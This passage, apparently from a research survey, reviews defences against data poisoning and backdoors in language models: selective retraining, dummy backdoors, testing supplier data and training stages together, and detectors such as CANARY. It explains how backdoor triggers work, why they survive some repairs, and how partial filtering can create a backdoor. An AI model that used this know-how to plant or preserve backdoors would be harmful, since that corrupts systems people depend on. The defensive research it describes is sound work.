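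They reset selected parts to their values before fine-tuning and retrained them for ten epochs on the same dataset without the poison.

| Parts retrained | Share of parameters | Average success of the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% |
| Embeddings only | 12% | 87% |
| Later MLP layers | 49% | 49% |
| Earlier MLP layers | 49% | 34% |
| All MLP layers | 66% | 27% |
| All MLP layers and embeddings | 78% | 23% |
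| Whole model | 100% | 23% |

The models' ordinary error rate was about 20 per cent, so 23 per cent is close to a complete repair. The models did not recover well unless the parameters were reset first.

This saves less than it seems to, because the company needs the original model and a clean version of the training data, and with those it could repeat the fine-tuning. The researchers also chose the layers by comparing the poisoned model with one trained on clean data, which the company would not yet have. Several groups make the repair harder, because the company must first find all of their poisoned examples. If it misses one group's examples, the retraining will teach the model that group's backdoor again.

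Another kind of repair does not require knowing the attacker's trigger or having the poisoned examples. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted their own backdoor, which made a model answer harmful requests when a known trigger was present. They then trained the model to refuse those requests even with the trigger. This also removed backdoors with other triggers, apparently because all the backdoors changed the model's internal state in similar ways.

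In one test, the training data contained three unknown backdoors, triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Before the repair, the backdoors worked on 57 to 96 per cent of harmful requests in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Afterwards, they worked on at most 4 per cent, and the models' scores on a general helpfulness test did not fall. In another test, with one backdoor in Llama, training on refusals alone was much less effective, leaving success rates of 24 to 88 per cent.

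However, the defender has to know what the unknown backdoors do. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model produce insults, removing it did not reliably remove another that made the model answer harmful requests. A company facing groups with different aims would need a separate dummy backdoor for each aim, which the researchers warn could be costly and make the model less useful.

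Kim and Lee suppress an attacker's backdoor by adding harmless ones. They found that four defensive triggers worked better than two, but six worked worse than four. They think that with too many triggers, a model learns to respond to anything odd in a prompt. If so, many independent attackers could unintentionally teach a model to do the same.

### Testing data and stages together

A company that buys data from ten suppliers has to test the mixture as well as each delivery, because clean data can activate a poison that has no effect alone. *Homeopathic Learning* demonstrates this effect. It also suggests, but does not test, removing features that reveal a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing the data.

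Testing the mixture takes only one training run, but it doesn't reveal who supplied the poison. Leaving out one supplier at a time takes ten more runs, and this can fail if two suppliers planted the same backdoor, because either one's data may be enough to keep the backdoor working. Leaving out each possible pair in turn takes 45 runs.

Testers may not know what trigger to try, so it also helps to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' internal states on ordinary prompts. The method separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly when 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, whereas harmful behaviour appeared in the models' answers only above 7.5 per cent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses an AI agent that reads the fine-tuning data, questions both models and decides whether the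 data were malicious.

Stages of training need joint tests for the same reason as datasets. Sanderson and colleagues found that two poisons could succeed together after each had failed alone, and they call for audits of the whole post-training process instead of the usual checks on each stage. One way is to plant harmless test backdoors and see which survive to the end. With three stages, each either clean or poisoned, there are eight combinations. Running each combination from the beginning means training 24 stages. Combinations that start the same way can share their early stages, which reduces the number to 14, but the last and often most expensive stage still has to run eight times. Repeating everything three times to allow for chance brings the total to 42.

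### Tests against several independent groups

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested any of these defences on a large language model poisoned by several independent groups with different targets. The table shows how closely the main experiments matched that scenario.

| Defence | Models tested | Poison in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Small classifiers | A guarantee that weakens with each poisoned record, and one group |
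| BaDLoss | Image classifiers | Up to seven attacks, all with different targets |
| GradSentry | Llama-2-7B | One attack at a time |
| Voting | Language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | A proof for any poison up to a limit, and one attack at a time |
| Selective retraining | Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters | Several triggers, one target |
| Dummy backdoor | Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Three triggers, one behaviour |

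The guarantees for voting and private training already cover independent groups because they depend only on the total number of poisoned examples, though the one for private training may hold for only a few such examples. Where no guarantee applies, a test would have to measure each group's success separately, because removing one group's poison can help its rival. Suppose one group's 100 recipes link "zumble" to desserts, while 60 from a rival group and 50 from ordinary cooks link it to main courses. An ideal learner answers "main course", by 110 recipes to 100. If a filter removes only the rival group's recipes, perhaps because its members all copied the same text, the learner answers "dessert", by 100 to 50. Removing more than a third of the poison has then created a backdoor.
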